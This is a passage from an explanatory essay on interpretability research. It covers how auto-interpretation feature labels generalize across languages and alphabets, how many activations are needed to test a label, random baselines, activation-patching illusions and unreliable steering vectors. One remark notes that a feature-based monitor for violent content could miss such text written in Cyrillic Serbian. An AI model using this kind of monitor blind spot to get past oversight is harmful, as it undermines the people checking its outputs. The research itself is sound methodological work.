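Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment with BERT showed that the theme shared by the sentences that most activate a neuron can change completely from one dataset to another. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, changed the language but kept the meaning. Serbian is especially useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple rule converts one into the other, so the letters of a sentence can change while its words and meaning stay exactly the same.

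The experiment used 300 sentences and Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google. For each sentence, Karne looked for features that were active at the last token of both the English original and a reworded Russian version. A feature active for both is probably responding to meaning, since the two versions share neither words nor letters. Karne then kept the features whose Neuronpedia labels described a subject, such as "Olympic athletes", and checked how often they were inactive for other versions of the sentence.

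| Version of the sentence | Silent at layer 16 | Silent at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

Near the end of the network, a feature did not respond to about one in every three or four Serbian sentences. The "Olympic athletes" feature responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-alphabet Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. No one would expect this from the label. Someone who used a feature labelled "violent content" to monitor a model could miss violent text in the less common alphabet.

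The gap between English and Serbian comes partly from how Karne chose the features. They all had to respond to the English and Russian versions of the sentence, so they were bound to do fairly well on rewordings in those languages. Karne acknowledges that this makes the differences between languages upper limits. Word order may also matter, because the test uses only the last token and a translation can end on a different word.

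The study's strongest result is the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets. Neither objection applies to it, because the features did not have to respond to either version and both versions end on the same word. At layer 53, features were silent 1.35 times as often for Cyrillic as for Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48).

However, this result is mainly about features. When Karne included features whose labels did not describe a subject, the miss rates were statistically indistinguishable. Labels from two different language models also gave nearly the same ratio. So the features picked out by the labels behaved no worse than others. Many features share a limit that the labels omitted because the examples used to write them didn't reveal it.

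Karne suggests that features respond less reliably to forms of writing that are rare in training data. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian of 6% to 7% and Serbian of less than 0.3%. About 70% of Serbian usage is in the Latin alphabet. Miss rates rise as the forms become rarer, but many other explanations would also fit results from only four forms of writing in three languages.

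The experiment also can't show whether the model or the autoencoder is responsible. In this kind of autoencoder, a feature counts as active only if its signal exceeds a threshold learned during training. If the autoencoder was trained on little Cyrillic Serbian, the learned threshold could have suited English but excluded a weaker, genuine signal. Training it on more Serbian might produce features that respond in both alphabets, or separate features for each. In either case, the old labels would not carry over automatically, because a newly trained autoencoder has different features. Researchers would have to match old and new features by their activations before they could say whether a label had changed.

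### Labelling in 2026

Despite these findings, researchers still often label features from a few strong examples. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses at most five top-activating samples per feature and has a language model describe the feature in one sentence without hedging. It then tests the description on new positive samples and random negatives, and reports an F1 score as a rough measure of confidence. F1 was among the scores that passed the sanity checks, but those checks used a representative set of inputs. If the new positive samples also activate the feature strongly, the penalty-kick label could get an F1 close to 1, compared with 0.32 on the whole dataset.

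The instructions for the labelling model can also favour narrow labels. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) follows the advice to combine inputs and outputs, giving the model text that strongly activates a feature and the tokens that the feature promotes. But it instructs the model to prefer a specific entity, such as one city, to a broader category when the promoted tokens form a tight cluster. That is reasonable for describing what the feature promotes, but the label could leave out other things that activate the feature.

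Other researchers give the labels less weight or test them more thoroughly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check and treats its own labels as brief aids to the reader. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have a language model generate competing explanations for a feature, write prompts intended to distinguish them, and revise the explanations based on the resulting activations. They report that this produces better explanations than a single attempt. In the football example, such a system could test "penalty kicks" against "restarts of play" by writing a passage about a corner kick, but only if it had generated the second explanation.

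Neuroscientists have begun to use automatic labels too. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes neurons in the monkey visual system in ordinary language. It warns that traditional experiments, with hundreds to thousands of stimuli, may miss the images a neuron responds to most strongly. To search more widely, it uses digital twins, which are models that predict how a real neuron would respond, and generates new images to test each description. A digital twin can process far more images than a monkey can look at, but it learns from the neuron's responses to a limited set of images, so its predictions are least certain for images unlike any the monkey saw.

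## How should a unit be tested before it is named?

A few strong examples are enough to suggest a name for a unit, but researchers need different evidence to test that name. The procedure below combines checks that neuroscientists and network researchers have mostly used separately. Researchers can run all of these checks on an artificial network, but some would take far longer than a recording session with a patient allows.

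### State the claim and its rivals

Researchers should first write down what they think activates the unit, how high an activation must be to count, and what else could explain the responses so far. For the football feature in the previous section, the claim might be that at least 95% of its activations come from passages about penalty kicks. But the feature might respond to every restart of play, or just to the word "penalty". A passage about a corner kick would test for restarts, and one about a tax penalty would test for the word.

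The list should include at least one broader and one narrower explanation, because *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* links most labelling failures to names that are too broad or too narrow.

Sometimes the available inputs can't separate two explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that claims about networks need ordinary statistical safeguards, and it recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of choosing one. Following this advice, researchers might label a patient's neuron "this actress or her series".

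The claim also needs to specify the population of inputs it covers, such as English news reports or the people a patient can recognise. Researchers can sample news reports at random. For a patient, they could compile a long list of familiar people and places before the recording and draw some of the pictures from it at random. But the randomly drawn pictures would replace pictures of the patient's favourites, which are more likely to produce responses.

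A unit's label needs to be tested on inputs that weren't used to choose it, because a search through many units will find some that fit the original inputs by chance. For text, the test passages should come from different documents than the original ones, because sentences from the same document share names and phrases.

### How many activations to check

Suppose a unit has a second meaning that makes up a share q of its activations. If researchers draw n activations at random, the chance that none of them shows the second meaning is (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this must be no more than 0.05, so

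n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

For a second meaning that makes up 5% of activations, the formula gives 58.4, so researchers need 59. For 1%, they need 299.

| Share of activations with the second meaning | Chance that 20 random activations miss it | Random activations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

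These are minimum numbers. A researcher might dismiss a single case as an oddity, and seeing at least three cases of a 5% meaning takes 124 activations. If the person reading the examples notices only 80% of the cases, finding one takes 74 activations instead of 59. The activations must also be independent, so 59 activations from three match reports are much weaker evidence than 59 from different reports.

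The top 20 examples don't provide this guarantee, because the formula applies only when every activation is equally likely to be selected. The football feature's 50 strongest activations all come from passages about penalty kicks, so the top 20 include no other restarts, even though other restarts account for 80% of the feature's activations. Twenty random activations would almost certainly include some of them, since the chance of missing them all is 0.2^20, or about one in 100 trillion.

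If strong activations are rare, a random sample may contain very few of them. To check the whole range of activation strengths, researchers should divide it into bands and draw 59 activations from each.

Collecting 59 responses from one neuron is impractical in a patient. A neuron that responds to 0.54% of pictures, the average sparseness reported by Waydo and colleagues, would produce that many only after about 11,000 pictures, which would take 55 hours at the usual pace. In 15 minutes, a monkey can view as many pictures as Shi and colleagues used, which would produce about 58 responses from a cell that responds to only 2% of them. But researchers would need to repeat the pictures to rule out random bursts of firing.

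### Add lookalikes and a second dataset

Even a large random sample can't separate two things that always occur together, like the tanks and blue skies in the earlier example. Researchers need hard negatives, such as blue skies without tanks, and examples of the concept outside its usual context, such as tanks under cloudy skies. They can choose these examples by considering what else might explain the unit's responses. When recording from a patient, a computer can choose lookalikes during the session, as in the closed-loop experiment.

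Researchers should then repeat the test on a second dataset from a different source and report the two results separately. For text, the second dataset could use another style, language or alphabet. If the label holds in only one dataset, researchers should state that limit in the label.

### Compare the unit with random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had run many tests without correcting for how many they ran, so some gave positive results by chance.

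The paper reports a similar result for a version of BERT with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the network's activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this from the activations with some success. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations. Results that are well above chance but no better than a randomised network's are harder to judge.

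Researchers can put random directions from the same layer, or units from a randomised network, through the same naming procedure. Random directions show whether the unit is special within its layer, and a randomised network shows whether training made a difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that this can require little computation. If a unit scores higher than all 20 random comparisons, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%.

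Beating all 20 comparisons is enough for one unit chosen in advance, but not for a whole catalogue of units. Among 1,000 units no better than random, about 48 would beat all 20 by chance. A strict correction for 1,000 tests would require about 20,000 comparisons per unit.

### Report precision at natural frequencies

Drawing the same number of activations from each band makes strong activations look more common than they are, so researchers have to weight the results by how often each band occurs. Here is an invented example:

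| Activation | Number in the dataset | Share that fits the label | Number that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |
| Medium | 9,000 | 60% | 5,400 |
| Weak | 90,000 | 20% | 18,000 |

The label fits only 24,350 of the 100,000 activations, so its precision is 24%, although the simple average of the three shares is 58%. The 24% figure is the one to use when working with all the activations, but someone who plans to use only strong ones needs the 95% figure.

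Hard negatives should be left out of this calculation because researchers deliberately included more of them than anyone would normally encounter. Measuring recall requires a separate sample of inputs that contain the concept, chosen without looking at the unit's activations.

How much of this researchers can do depends on what they are studying:

| Step | Patient | Monkey | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
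| Test on new data | A second session, if the wire still records the same neuron | A second set of pictures | Data set aside in advance |
| Add hard negatives | A few | Hundreds, including generated images | Thousands |
| Compare with chance | Shuffle the responses among the pictures | The same | Also use random directions and randomised networks |
| Use natural frequencies | Rough estimates from the patient's habits | Rough estimates | Counts from ordinary text or images |
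| Change the activity | Stimulate many neurons at once | Stimulate groups of cells | Change any unit |

### What changing a unit can show

To find out whether the rest of the system uses a unit, researchers have to change the unit's activity and observe the effect on the output. In a neural network, they can switch the unit off, strengthen it, or replace its activation with the one it has for a different input, a method called activation patching.

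Switching off one unit may have little effect even if its job is important, because other units may do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out a further limit. Removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training of image classifiers, so that each network minimised

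classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. The selectivity measure uses essentially the same formula as CCMAS, with the class that gave each unit its highest average activation.

In ResNet18, the main network, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on new images from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest setting, and at a high setting accuracy fell to about 25%. In another network, reducing selectivity to about a twentieth of its normal level lowered accuracy by only about 2%.

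The networks might have moved their selectivity from single units into combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective under the penalty, though their selectivity changed little in the last two layers tested. They remained more selective than single units.

These results are good evidence that image classifiers don't need highly class-selective units. They don't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units, because a network trained with the penalty may learn to solve the task differently. They also provide little evidence about units that detect features such as fur or wheels. Many classes share these features, so the units score low on class selectivity.

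### The right answer through the wrong pathway

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether neurons represent a year. Researchers can also use it to look for the part of a model that carries a landmark's location. They copy activity from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" and check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". They can also patch a single direction, which is a weighted combination of units. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show that patching a direction can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

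A layer with two units is enough to show how. Unit A is 1 for the Paris sentence and −1 for the Rome sentence, but nothing later in the model reads it. Unit B can change the answer, but it is 0 for both sentences, because the model normally finds the answer through another route. A researcher now patches the direction that combines A and B equally, which makes their sum for the Rome sentence match their sum for the Paris sentence. The sum has to rise from −1 to 1, so each unit rises by 1:

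(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Unit B is now active, although neither sentence activates it, and the answer may change to "Paris". The researcher could easily conclude that this direction normally carries the location. But patching either unit alone would have no effect, because nothing uses A's output and B is 0 for both sentences.

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in the language model GPT-2 Small, which can work out which of two people receives something. For example, if a sentence mentions Mary and John and then describes John handing over some milk, the model names Mary as the recipient. They used optimisation to find directions that seemed to carry the order of the two names, then patched them between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong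 name on average, and a negative value means its preference for the right name grew.

| What the researchers patched | In one MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without the part that nothing reads | 14% | 128% |
| All the activity at that point | −8% | 124% |

The direction in the residual stream, the main channel between layers, gave similar results in all three tests, as a genuine direction should. The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part of it that the rest of the model doesn't use. They could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing that layer's weights with random numbers.

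The effect was clearer when they fitted a separate direction to each of 40 pairs of facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. The directions changed the model's answers, but stopped doing so once the part that later computation doesn't use was removed, and patching the whole layer did almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

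Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Geiger is an author of both papers.) They show that in a tiny example network, a direction that everyone agrees is genuine loses 80% of its effect when the part that the rest of the network doesn't use is removed, so this test can reject a correct explanation. They also note that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. In the experiments on facts, a direction fitted to and tested on the same pair may only have been trained to return one answer.

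The objection to the test is sound, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole MLP layer had the opposite effect to patching the direction. Researchers should therefore also compare the effects of these two patches. They should fit each direction to many examples and test it on others, as Wu and colleagues recommend.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Some experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15. Activations outside the ordinary range can be harmless, but they can also trigger hidden pathways that seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

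Measuring how unusual an intervention's activations are doesn't show whether its result is misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this by giving real models extra pathways that have no effect on the ordinary test prompts. The researchers then know which interventions are misleading and can score methods for detecting them. A method that finds these planted pathways could still miss ones that arise during training.

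### Averages can hide opposite effects

Interventions should also be tested on varied inputs. Suppose strengthening a unit raises a model's preference for an answer by 3 points on two-thirds of inputs and lowers it by 2 points on the rest. On average, the preference rises by 1.3 points, which seems to confirm the label, even though the unit has the opposite effect on a third of the inputs.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found this pattern with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to encourage a behaviour. They calculated each vector as the average difference between activations with and without the behaviour, then tested it on 500 new questions. Across 36 datasets, the average effect was in the intended direction for all seven ways of writing the training prompts.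 But about a third of individual answers moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. The experiment covered only one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, but *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already reported datasets in which almost half the inputs moved the wrong way.

The vectors may be unreliable partly because they also capture something other than the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the earlier study partly attributed the unreliability to models' preferences for particular answers, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even when the training data were balanced.

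More training examples make a vector more stable but not necessarily more reliable. Braun and colleagues found that vectors based on 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those based on 200 to 500 were almost identical. Their main experiment used 250 examples, and a third of the answers still moved the wrong way. Steering worked better when the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions, so researchers can check how similar these directions are before relying on the average.

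The same problem can occur when researchers switch units off. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study in which removing class-selective units made some classes harder to recognise and others easier, often with no change in overall accuracy. Researchers should therefore report the share of inputs affected in each direction as well as the average effect. The sample-size formula applies here too. Even in Braun and colleagues' most reliable dataset, where 3% of answers moved the wrong way, researchers would need 99 random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer.
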